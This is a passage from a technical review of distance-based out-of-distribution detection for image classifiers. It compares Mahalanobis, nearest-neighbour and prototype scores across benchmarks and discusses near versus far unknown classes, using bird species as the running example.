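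### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance divides the offset from a prototype along each direction by how much the training data vary in that direction. Suppose a prototype is at the origin and the known embeddings have standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3, but their Mahalanobis distances are 3/2 = 1.5 and 3/0.5 = 6. The embedding of a known bird could easily be at (3, 0), but at (0, 3) it would be six standard deviations from the prototype.

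Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the distance as an OOD score for deep networks. Their prototypes are the class means $m_c$. They estimate the variation from all $n$ training images together, after subtracting from each embedding the mean of its own class:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_c \sum_{x \in S_c} (\phi(x) - m_c)(\phi(x) - m_c)^\top$$

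$$d_M(z, m_c) = \sqrt{(z - m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each dimension and the covariance of each pair of dimensions. Lee and colleagues omit the square root, which doesn't change how the images rank by distance. With many dimensions, a distance can't be interpreted like an ordinary number of standard deviations. If 1,024-dimensional embeddings followed a bell curve exactly, a typical known image would be at a distance of about 32 from its class mean (with the square root), and the 95% threshold would be about 33.

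Using one $\Sigma$ for every class amounts to modelling each class as a bell curve (a multivariate Gaussian) with its own centre and a common shape. Lee and colleagues justify the model by its link to the softmax. The logarithm of such a density is a constant minus half the squared distance, and

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} d_M^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + m_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2} m_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} m_c.$$

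The first term is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two form a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, like the logits of an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings of a softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussians of this kind. This inference is weak because softmax training constrains only the terms that differ between classes, and the absolute distance of an image from a class also depends on the first term.

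They found that picking the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This supports using class means as prototypes, but it is weak evidence about how the classes are shaped, because an input is classified correctly whenever the correct class's mean is the closest.

Their detection results depended heavily on two additions. One nudges each input slightly in the direction that brings it closer to the nearest class, which moves known and unknown images apart. The other combines scores from several layers, with weights that Lee and colleagues fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN's house numbers as OOD, the FPR95 was:

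| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last embedding only | 45.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 3.6% |

The distance by itself detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the softmax score but clearly worse than ODIN. Most later work still uses this plain version on the last embedding, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the method this way. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest prototype.

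### The argument for the signal

Whichever distance the designer picks, reading a large score as a warning relies on four premises:

- The embeddings of each known class form a compact group.
- The prototypes cover these groups, so every known image has one nearby.
- Unknown inputs land outside the groups.
- One threshold suits all classes.

If all four conditions hold, known images score below the threshold and unknown images score above it. Held-out images of known classes are enough to test compactness, coverage and the shared threshold, but not where unknown inputs lie relative to the prototypes.

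Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, carried out such tests on large ImageNet classifiers. They started from a case where the more accurate classifier was worse at detecting OOD images. SwinV2 classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and ViT-augreg 84.5%. But with the Mahalanobis score on NINCO, an OOD image set whose makers removed pictures of ImageNet classes, SwinV2 had an FPR95 of 58.2% and ViT-augreg 31.3%.

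The ID data alone can show why the score performed badly on SwinV2. Müller and Hein drew artificial embeddings from the fitted bell curves and compared their lengths with those of the real embeddings. For SwinV2, the real lengths varied far more than the artificial ones, both within and between classes, while for ViT-augreg the two roughly matched. They also measured how much the variance of a single class differs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for ViT-augreg, or typical differences of about 50% and 22%. Other networks on which the score performed badly also had more extreme embeddings than a bell curve predicts. A designer can run all of these checks before seeing any unknown images.

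Müller and Hein tested the shared threshold by looking at which known images SwinV2 rejected. At 95% acceptance, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. The standard ImageNet test set has 50 images per class, so random rejections would have come from about 920 classes. Some classes therefore account for much more than their share of the false alarms.

Uneven false alarms also affect the detection of unknown inputs. Suppose two equally common classes form circular normal distributions in two dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other of 0.9. A shared threshold that accepts 95% of inputs from the two classes combined is about 1.9. It rejects almost none of the tight class and 10% of the loose one. A threshold that accepts 95% of the tight class alone would be 0.73, so an unknown species at a distance of 1.2 from the tight class's prototype is accepted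 only because the loose class raises the shared threshold.

Many species have too few photographs to set a separate threshold for each one. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and if half are used for training, 29 are left. Under the 95% rule, the threshold is then the largest of the 29 scores, and the true false-alarm rate for that species could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12%.

Whether unknown inputs land outside the known groups has to be tested, and they are least likely to when they resemble a known class. Ming and colleagues expect unknown classes to lie between the known ones, as a fox would between cats and dogs, which is a reason to spread the prototypes apart. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a loss that groups images by class, they measured an average angle of only about 30 degrees between in-distribution and out-of-distribution embeddings, which they considered too small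 for reliable detection.

### Nearest neighbours instead of prototypes

A detector that stores exemplars can avoid assumptions about the shape of a class. The score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* is the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest exemplar, with all embeddings scaled to length 1:

$$r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|_2$$

With $k = 1$, one odd training image would make any input near it look familiar, and a larger $k$ guards against that. The researchers compared ten values of $k$ in a validation test and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

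Their main comparison was with SSD+, which measures Mahalanobis distance to class means. Both detectors used the same network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes other classes away. The table gives the FPR95 on four sets of OOD images and, in the last column, the result when only a random 1% of the training embeddings were stored:

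| OOD images | SSD+ | Nearest neighbours, all embeddings | Nearest neighbours, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature) | 57.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.2% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 81.2% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Textures | 36.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 38.5% | 39.2% |

The researchers attribute the gap to the bell-curve assumption, which is less plausible with 1,000 classes and more varied data. They also formally tested the embeddings for normality, and every class failed. But with hundreds of images per class, a class can fail such a test even when its distribution is close enough to normal for detection.

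Müller and Hein's results suggest that scaling the embeddings also matters. They too tested a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive loss, on five OOD sets. Nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 47.0%. Mahalanobis distance had 95.5% on the raw embeddings, but 44.5% after every embedding was scaled to length 1. Nearest neighbours depend just as much on scaling, and without it their FPR95 in the 2022 study was 61 percentage points higher. On such a network, class means with a shared covariance can therefore match a method that stores the whole training set. Across all 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested, even unscaled Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than nearest neighbours, at 42.5% against 48.9%.

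The 2022 paper also proves that thresholding $r_k$ gives the same decisions as an ideal detector with estimated densities. The proof assumes that OOD inputs fall outside the dense regions of the known data and are equally likely to appear anywhere else. For similar species, the first assumption is the most doubtful.

### What a few points per class leave out

Prototypes are attractive because they take up little memory. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and storing a 2,048-number embedding for each takes roughly 10 gigabytes. Storing a thousand class means takes 8 megabytes, and a shared covariance matrix adds 17 megabytes.

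Averaging a class into one prototype hides separate clusters within it, such as males and females, and discards how widely the class spreads and in which directions. The covariance matrix restores some of this information, but only as one average shape for all classes. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) represents the clusters by modelling each class as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, with the same number of prototypes for every class. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) argues that a fixed number is wasteful for simple classes and too small for complex ones, and lets the number vary by class.

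Some of this detail matters little, since storing only 1% of ImageNet, roughly ten images per class, raised the average FPR95 by just 0.7 points. The full version wasn't especially sensitive to detail either. It used the distance to the 1,000th neighbour, and a class has about 1,000 images, so its score is roughly the radius of a ball containing as many embeddings as a whole class. That is closer to a distance from the class as a whole than the name "nearest neighbour" suggests.

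Results from 2026 also disagree about whether the choice of distance matters. *COMBOOD* (2026) found nearest-neighbour distance more accurate than Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from just before the logits, both for unknown classes similar to the known ones and for those different from them. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), a study of unusual events in surveillance video, found almost no difference. Its detectors used embeddings from frozen networks to compare video frames with normal footage. When the test footage came from the same dataset as the normal footage, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 70.7% and Mahalanobis distance 70.4%. On footage from another dataset, they fell to 50.5% and 49.7%, about the level of chance. Both failed because the embeddings described the look of a particular scene. The study fitted one bell curve to all normal frames, so it has no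 classes or class prototypes, but the result suggests that a better distance can't make up for a poor embedding.

### Africa's Big Five

*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) compared detection by class means and by neighbours on images of animals. The known classes were buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino, with about 79,000 training images. The unknown classes were impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo, with 5,000 images each. The researchers chose these mainly because they can be mistaken for the known animals. In a poorly lit camera-trap picture, for example, the pattern of a cheetah or giraffe can look like a leopard's.

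They froze a pre-trained network and trained a small classifier on its embeddings. Their nearest-class-mean method finds the closest class mean by Euclidean distance and accepts the image if the classifier predicts the same class. The neighbour method uses a majority vote among the 50 nearest embeddings instead of the closest mean. Neither method sets a distance threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the bird at (10, 9) would pass if the classifier also predicted the class at (4, 0), however far the bird is from that class.

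The researchers also tried a graded version of each rule, which measures how well the classifier's probabilities agree with the distances to all the class means or with the neighbours' votes. With a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbours agree with the classifier | 63.4% |
| Class mean agrees with the classifier | 69.3% |
| Neighbours, graded | 70.2% |
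| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 73.7% |
| Highest softmax probability | 74.4% |
| Class mean, graded | 80.1% |
| GROOD (class means combined with logits) | 82.4% |

Class means beat neighbours in both versions, by 6 and 10 points. The comparison isn't clean, because the neighbour method searched a separate set of embeddings that the researchers had trained with a contrastive loss. Still, it shows that five averages can compete with a large store of examples. The yes-or-no rule for class means did worse than the softmax, however, so the graded comparison matters as much as the prototypes. Muthivhi and colleagues emphasise other measures, on which the yes-or-no rule looks stronger. It had the best score of all methods on AUTC, which measures how widely known and unknown scores are separated over all thresholds.

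The choice of pre-trained network mattered more than the choice between means and neighbours. With the graded class-mean method, AUROC was 80.1% on the ImageNet network and 65.1% on BioCLIP, a model trained on a wide range of organisms. On MegaClassifier and SpeciesNet, two networks trained on wildlife, it was 53.2% and 54.2%, hardly better than chance. The SpeciesNet figure may be too low, because the researchers had to convert the network between software formats and could not vouch for the result. The ImageNet network had probably seen four of the six "unknown" animals during pre-training, since the standard ImageNet categories include zebra, cheetah, impala and hippopotamus. Those four were unknown only to the classifier built on top of it.

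## What makes unknown classes near or far

Researchers call unknown classes near-OOD when they resemble the known ones and far-OOD when they do not. In a medical example from *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020), a system that detects diseases will often process data from patients with an unusual combination of conditions (near-OOD), and much less often an image from a completely broken sensor (far-OOD). Researchers measure closeness in several ways, so the same unknown class can be near by one measure and far by another.

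### The two groups in OpenOOD

The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, described in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), separated near-OOD from far-OOD datasets by the kind of shift. Near-OOD datasets differ from the known data only in meaning, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in visual domain. The definition doesn't specify how much the meaning has to change. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the near group consists of notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) because both have a similar background style, so a shirt is near-OOD for a digit classifier. The project's list of benchmarks also includes one for COVID-19 X-rays, with CT scans and X-rays of bones as near-OOD.

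Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, concentrates on these groups:

| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet (all 1,000 classes, or 200 of them) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (nature), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

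The CIFAR groups are easy to justify. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so their images look alike, and Tiny ImageNet also shows individual objects. Digits, textures and scenes differ from these images in both meaning and low-level image statistics. Even so, for the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the known classes.

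ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that a photograph of almost any object resembles one of them, and Zhang and colleagues found it "hard or ambiguous" to separate near datasets from far ones by label. Instead, they ran the detectors first and then grouped the datasets by how difficult they were to detect. The near group includes SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard, named after the Semantic Shift Benchmark, has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand.

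In the 2022 version of the benchmark, the far group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN, while iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were in the near group. Version 1.5 moved both to the far group. The photographs still come from the same sources, but "near" now means "hard to detect", so detectors score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD group partly by definition. The groups are still useful for comparing detectors, because every detector is tested on the same images.

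### Where distance-based detectors gain and lose

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC of five distance-based methods and, in the last row, of the plain softmax score. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
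|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |

On ImageNet, CIDER beats the softmax score by 7 points on far-OOD images but does 7 points worse on near-OOD images. Nearest neighbours and ViM show the same reversal. Only relative Mahalanobis distance beats the softmax score on near-OOD images, and only by a point. Someone who chose a detector by its far-OOD score would therefore pick ViM or CIDER, which are worse at detecting similar classes than the softmax score the classifier already provides.

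Plain Mahalanobis distance does badly on both groups, but this may be due more to the network than to the distance. Müller and Hein got much better results from Mahalanobis distance on another ResNet-50 just by scaling the embeddings.

The gap between near and far is much smaller on CIFAR-10, and four of the five distance-based methods beat the softmax on both groups. This is probably because most of the "near" classes aren't very similar to the known ones. There are only ten known classes, and many of the objects in CIFAR-100 don't closely resemble any of them.

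Progress on the near group has been slower. Zhang and colleagues observe that methods that score higher on far-OOD on ImageNet also tend to score higher on near-OOD, but by a smaller margin. One of their strongest combinations uses ASH, which removes many of the smaller activations inside the network, with a network trained on artificially mixed and altered images. It scored 82.2% on near-OOD and 96.1% on far-OOD.

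Wizwand's *near ood detection*, a web page that collects published results, has newer figures. In June 2026, its best near-OOD result for the 200-class version of ImageNet was 85.3%, from a method called RankOOD, compared with 83.3% for the softmax score in the version 1.5 tests. For CIFAR-10, the top entry was outlier exposure, which trains on extra OOD images, with the same 94.8% as in the version 1.5 table. These results show no sign of a breakthrough on near-OOD images, but lists like this mix different experimental set-ups and can miss papers, so they are a poor basis for estimating the rate of progress.

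### Distance in a taxonomy

A taxonomy makes closeness in meaning explicit. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024), in *COOD*, worked on recognising species, which biologists have already arranged in a tree. Their taxon distance adds up the weighted steps on the shortest path between two classes:

$$TD(a, b) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(a,b)} w_e$$

Here $w_e$ is the weight of step $e$. Steps higher in the tree have larger weights. Two species of the same genus, such as the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull (*Larus*), are at distance 1. A distance above 4 means two classes are not closely related.

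COOD detects unfamiliar images by combining 19 scores, several of them distances to nearest neighbours, using a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. One score is the taxon distance between the class the network predicts and the class the image's nearest neighbours indicate. If the network predicts a gull but the neighbours indicate an oak, the image is probably unfamiliar.

Hogeweg and colleagues did not report detection rates for each value of the taxon distance, but they tested three groups of unknown images at increasing distance from the known classes. The known classes were 972 kinds of vertebrate that occur in Norway. The threshold rejected 1% of the known images that the classifier had named correctly, and the share of unknown images detected was:

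| Unknown images | Images tested | COOD | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway (near) | 230 | 65.7% | 28.7% |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates (middle) | 5,617 | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet pictures of things other than organisms (far) | 5,706 | 94.6% | 55.3% |

COOD loses only 3 points between the far and middle groups, but 26 between the middle and near groups. With 230 images, the near figure could easily be off by 6 points in either direction, which is far too little to close the gap. The softmax score detected slightly more of the middle group than of the far group, so difficulty doesn't rise steadily as unknown classes get closer in the tree.

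The absolute rates for COOD are probably too favourable. The random forest had trained on other images from the same three groups, and Lee and Kang's experiments showed that much of such an advantage can disappear on a new dataset. The 1% false-alarm rate also excludes known animals that the classifier misidentified. With these included, COOD rejected about 4% of all known images.

### Shared attributes

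Ancestry is an imperfect guide to appearance. A swift looks much like a swallow in flight, but a taxonomy places them far apart because they belong to different orders of birds. Males and females of one species can look quite different, but the taxon distance between them is 0.

Counting shared attributes comes closer to what a camera records. Each species gets a list of visible attributes, and the closeness of an unknown species is the number it shares with the most similar known species. If the list covers the colour of the back, legs, head, bill and wingtips, the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull share three attributes out of five. Both have a white head, a yellow bill and black wingtips, but the herring gull has a pale grey back and pink legs, while the lesser black-backed gull has a dark grey back and yellow legs.

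The result depends on the list of attributes. If the list had a hundred, the two gulls might share 95, although nothing about the birds had changed. A count for the species is also a poor guide to a particular photograph. When a gull is swimming, its legs are under water, and one of the two differences in the example can't be seen.

### The classifier's own confusion

Confusion log probability (CLP), which Winkens and colleagues proposed, replaces the list of attributes with a measurement. They first train several classifiers on the known and unknown classes together, with labels for both. They then show these classifiers new images of the unknown classes and record how much probability goes to the known ones:

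$$\text{CLP}(U) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{x \in U} \; \sum_{k \in \text{known}} c_k(x)\right)$$

$U$ is the set of test images from the unknown class, and $c_k(x)$ is the probability of known class $k$, averaged over the classifiers (five ResNet-34 networks in the paper). If the classifiers assign an average of 20% of the probability to known classes, CLP is ln 0.2, or about −1.6. If they assign 0.1%, CLP is about −6.9. A CLP closer to zero means the unknown class is nearer to the known classes.

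Winkens and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects how alike the images look. An earlier measure, openness, uses only the numbers of classes in training and testing, so it gives the same value whether or not the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Distances between raw pixels can pick out only nearly identical images.

CLP can be computed for each class separately, and it varies widely within OpenOOD's near group. In the main chart of *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes, the CLP of CIFAR-100 classes ranges from about −7 to −1, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.1% to 37% if the logarithm is natural. OpenOOD counts leopards, oranges and oak trees all as near-OOD for CIFAR-10 because they come from CIFAR-100, although only the leopards resemble known classes (cats and dogs).

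CLP requires labelled examples of the unknown classes, so it can rate the difficulty of a test but can't help a detector in use. Classifiers that have learned the unknown classes may also distinguish them from the known ones by details that a network trained only on the known classes doesn't represent. A low CLP therefore shows that the images contain enough information to separate the classes, but not that a detector's embedding has kept that information.

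CLP is also an average, so the same value can describe quite different problems for a detector. A value of ln 0.1 could mean that the classifier assigns 10% of its probability to known classes for every image, or that it assigns all of its probability to known classes for one image in ten and none for the rest.

### When meaning and embedding disagree

Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect than near-OOD images, so closeness in meaning does not determine closeness in embedding space. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as the known data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD images, which showed unknown objects, and 77.8% on far-OOD images, which showed digits, textures and scenes.

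The reversal probably isn't limited to the softmax score, which is not a distance. SHE, which compares each embedding with a stored pattern for its predicted class, also scored higher on near classes (79.0%) than on far ones (76.9%), and this gap of 2 points is larger than the standard deviation between training runs in either group. Relative Mahalanobis distance had the expected order on the same networks, with 80.2% for near and 82.9% for far, so the order depends on how a detector uses the embedding as well as on the embedding itself.

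OpenOOD classes Tiny ImageNet as near to CIFAR-10 and house numbers as far. But in the tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network detected Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly and accepted half of the house numbers. Some widely used resized copies of Tiny ImageNet contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, and Zhang and colleagues exclude them for that reason. If the tests used those copies, the artefacts could explain the reversal.

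The broadest model that Hogeweg and colleagues tested sorts photographs into eight categories, such as plants, fungi and vertebrates. Cars are very different in meaning from all of these, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the softmax score detected only 12.1% of the cars, while COOD detected 97%. The information needed to recognise most of the cars as unfamiliar was available, but the softmax score captured little of it.

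### Adjacent classes

The opposite failure occurs when unknown images are almost the same as known ones except for the feature that defines the class. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this adjacent OOD. Their example is a dataset of facial expressions. If "surprise" is missing from training, a test image may show a surprised person who appears in the training images looking happy. The face, hair, lighting and style all match the known data.

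Their argument concerns networks that learn without class labels. Such a network solves a substitute task, for instance recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ (the person) and $x_2$ (the expression), and $x_1$ is enough for the substitute task. If training keeps only the information that the task requires, the embedding $z$ satisfies

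$$I(x_2; z) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The embedding then contains nothing about expressions, so no distance computed from it can separate known expressions from unknown ones. Restricting the training images to certain expressions doesn't help, because this leaves the variation between people unchanged. Yang, Yu and Desell call the result label blindness.

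Real networks do not discard information this perfectly, and a person's identity and expression are not completely independent in photographs. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and only experiments can show how close ordinary data come to it.

The researchers held out a random quarter of the classes in each of three datasets and repeated this three times. The datasets covered seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. One network learned from labels. Another learned with SimCLR, a method that pulls altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart. They also tried CLIPN, a variant of CLIP. The AUROCs were:

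| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, highest softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| CLIPN, one of three scoring rules | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The distance scores are close to chance on faces and cars, as expected from the argument. The network trained with labels does better, but its FPR95 is between 81% and 89%, so it too accepts most of the unknown images. CLIPN's results reflect its training data. These include many pictures captioned with the make and model of a car, so CLIPN was probably trained on many of the "unknown" cars, labelled by name. Pictures captioned as angry, however, often show something other than a face, such as a fist.

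This experiment puts distance scores at a disadvantage, because the Mahalanobis version measures the distance to a single centre for all the training data instead of a prototype for each class, and both distance scores use embeddings that Yang, Yu and Desell trained without labels. The results show that a distance can't recover what the embedding has lost, but not how well class prototypes from labelled training would do. The images were also only 64 × 64 pixels, which must make small differences between car models hard for any method to detect.

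The task that Yang, Yu and Desell presented in 2025 as new to OOD detection uses the same procedure as older open-set tests. In 2021, Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas held out exactly a quarter of their bird species and got an AUROC of 76.9% on whole images, which is within the range of the label-trained network above. The 2025 paper adds a reason to expect failure and deliberately chooses classes that share nearly everything. Held-out species from one bird collection usually fit that description, so they are adjacent as well as near.

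### Four hard cases

Take a classifier that has learned from photographs of many bird species, including the herring gull. It has never seen a lesser black-backed gull or any kind of owl. The definitions treat four new images as follows, with the last column an estimate, since nobody has measured these particular cases:

| New image | OpenOOD's 2022 definition | Distance to the nearest known species in the taxonomy | Confusion of classifiers trained on both |
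|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a lesser black-backed gull | near-OOD | 1 | high |
| Photograph of an owl | near-OOD | large for a bird | low |
| House number | far-OOD | undefined | very low |
| Drawing of a herring gull | ID | 0 | does not apply |

The gull is a near class by every measure. It is also the class for which a small distance to a prototype is most likely to mislead, because the nearest prototype probably belongs to a bird that differs from it in only a few details.

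The owl is near under some definitions and far under others. Its photos are in the same style as those of the known birds, so OpenOOD's original rule makes it as near as the gull, even though its face and posture are unlike those of any known species. The near group in the test by Hogeweg and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A vertebrate from outside Norway may or may not have a close relative among the known classes, so the detection rate of 65.7% is an average over both kinds and may be too high for those with a close relative.

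A house number is not in the tree of life, and bird attributes do not describe it, so it is far-OOD by any sensible definition. That does not guarantee that it is easy for a given detector to catch, as the CIFAR-100 results show.

A drawing of a known class counts as in-distribution, as does a blurry photograph of one, because only the style is new. Zhang and colleagues include such images among the known test inputs, a setup they call full-spectrum detection, and found it seriously challenging for all the methods they tried. A detector whose prototypes come from photographs may place the drawing far from all of them and reject it, even though the detector was trained on that class.

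If the drawing instead shows the lesser black-backed gull, both the class and the style are new, so OpenOOD's 2022 definition makes it far-OOD, while a photograph of the same species is near-OOD. The detector might well reject this drawing too, and the rejection would count as detecting an unknown species even though only the pencil style had triggered it.

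## Part prototypes tested on held-out birds

In 2022, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS used a ProtoPNet to detect unknown birds. They trained it on 150 of the 200 CUB species, then used the other 50 as near-OOD inputs and house numbers from SVHN as far-OOD inputs. They scored each input by its L2 (Euclidean) distance to the nearest prototype, so the detector needed no extra training or OOD examples. They describe the work, published at the VISIGRAPP computer vision conference in 2023, as a preliminary application of part prototypes.

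ProtoPNet's original settings use ten prototypes per species and 49 patches per image. With 150 species, one photograph gives 150 × 10 × 49 = 73,500 distances. The score is the smallest of these, so one close match anywhere in the picture is enough to make a bird look familiar.

The AUROC was 69.1% on the 50 unseen species and 95.8% on the house numbers. An AUROC of 69.1% means that if you pick one unseen and one known bird at random, the known bird is farther from the prototypes about 31% of the time. The distances of known and unseen birds overlapped heavily, while most house numbers were clearly farther away.

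### How many unseen birds would get through

The paper doesn't report an FPR95, but we can estimate one with the bell-curve formulas used earlier for other detectors. The result is an illustration, since it assumes that known and unknown scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Solving the AUROC formula for the distance between the two centres gives

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d),$$

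where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The steps are:

| Step | Unseen birds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.691 | 0.958 |
| $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ | 0.499 | 1.728 |
| $d$ | 0.705 | 2.444 |
| $1.645 - d$ | 0.940 | −0.799 |
| Estimated FPR95 | 83% | 21% |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds, the detector would also accept about 83% of unseen birds and 21% of images of house numbers. If 50 of 1,000 bird photographs showed unseen species, it would flag about 56 photographs, and only 9 of those would show unseen species.

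The assumption of equal spread matters less than one might fear. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a version of the formula that allows the two curves to have different widths. Written for a distance score, it is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_{\text{in}} - \Delta}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the standard deviations of the known and unknown scores and $\Delta$ is the distance between their means. Keeping the AUROC at 69.1%, the estimate for unseen birds rises to 90% if the known scores are 25% more spread out than the unknown ones, and falls to 75% in the opposite case. For house numbers, the two estimates are 24% and 18%. In the bird tests of Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas, the equal-spread formula gave rates 8 to 13 points below the measured ones. They used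 a different score, but this suggests that 83% is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Which 50 species were unseen

CUB lists its species alphabetically by the last word of their English names. According to the caption of the results chart, the model was trained on the "first 150 classes". If "first" refers to this order, the last known species is the sage thrasher, and the unseen ones are 7 vireos, 25 warblers, 2 waterthrushes, 2 waxwings, 6 woodpeckers, 7 wrens and the common yellowthroat.

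The split therefore appears to remove whole groups. A random choice of 50 species would have removed about 6 of the 25 warblers and left about 19 similar ones among the known classes. With this split, the detector mostly had to notice new groups of birds, such as woodpeckers, rather than new species within groups it knew. That probably makes the test easier than "50 held-out species" suggests.

The separation isn't perfect, because English names don't always follow ancestry. The first 150 classes include the northern flicker, which is a woodpecker, and the ovenbird and American redstart, which belong to the warbler family. The ovenbird also looks a lot like the two unseen waterthrushes. The split may also have the opposite effect and make unseen warblers harder to recognise as new, because a network that was never trained to tell one warbler from another may not have learned the markings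 that distinguish them. Repeating the test with a random split would show which effect is larger. Until then, 69.1% is not a reliable figure for closely related species.

### One network and no baseline

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report one trained model and no competing score. Without the softmax score from the same network, we can't tell whether the nearest-prototype distance did badly or the birds were hard for any detector. ODIN reached 76.9% on whole images in a similar 2021 test by Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas, but they used a different network, so this is only a hint that a better result was possible.

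They also don't report repeated runs. If half of the photographs were used for testing, the near result comes from about 4,350 known and 1,450 unseen birds. The choice of photographs alone would then make the AUROC uncertain by about 2 points in either direction. Retraining the network or choosing other species could change it more.

SVHN's pictures measure 32 × 32 pixels and must be enlarged sevenfold to fit a network that takes 224 × 224. Enlarging makes them blurry, and part of the 95.8% far result may come from the blur. The paper's other ProtoPNet experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. This one probably did too, so some of the "unseen" species may not have been entirely new to the network.

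The researchers caution that their approach "might not be an absolute representative" of how well known and unknown inputs separate in embedding space. This is fair, because the approach uses only the smallest of 73,500 distances and discards nearly everything else in the embedding. A poor result with that one distance doesn't show that the embedding contains no information about unseen species.

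None of these problems could easily explain the whole 27-point gap between birds and house numbers. The test is good evidence that the signal is much weaker for unseen birds, though not a reliable measure of how weak it is.

### Part detectors tested on cars and pets

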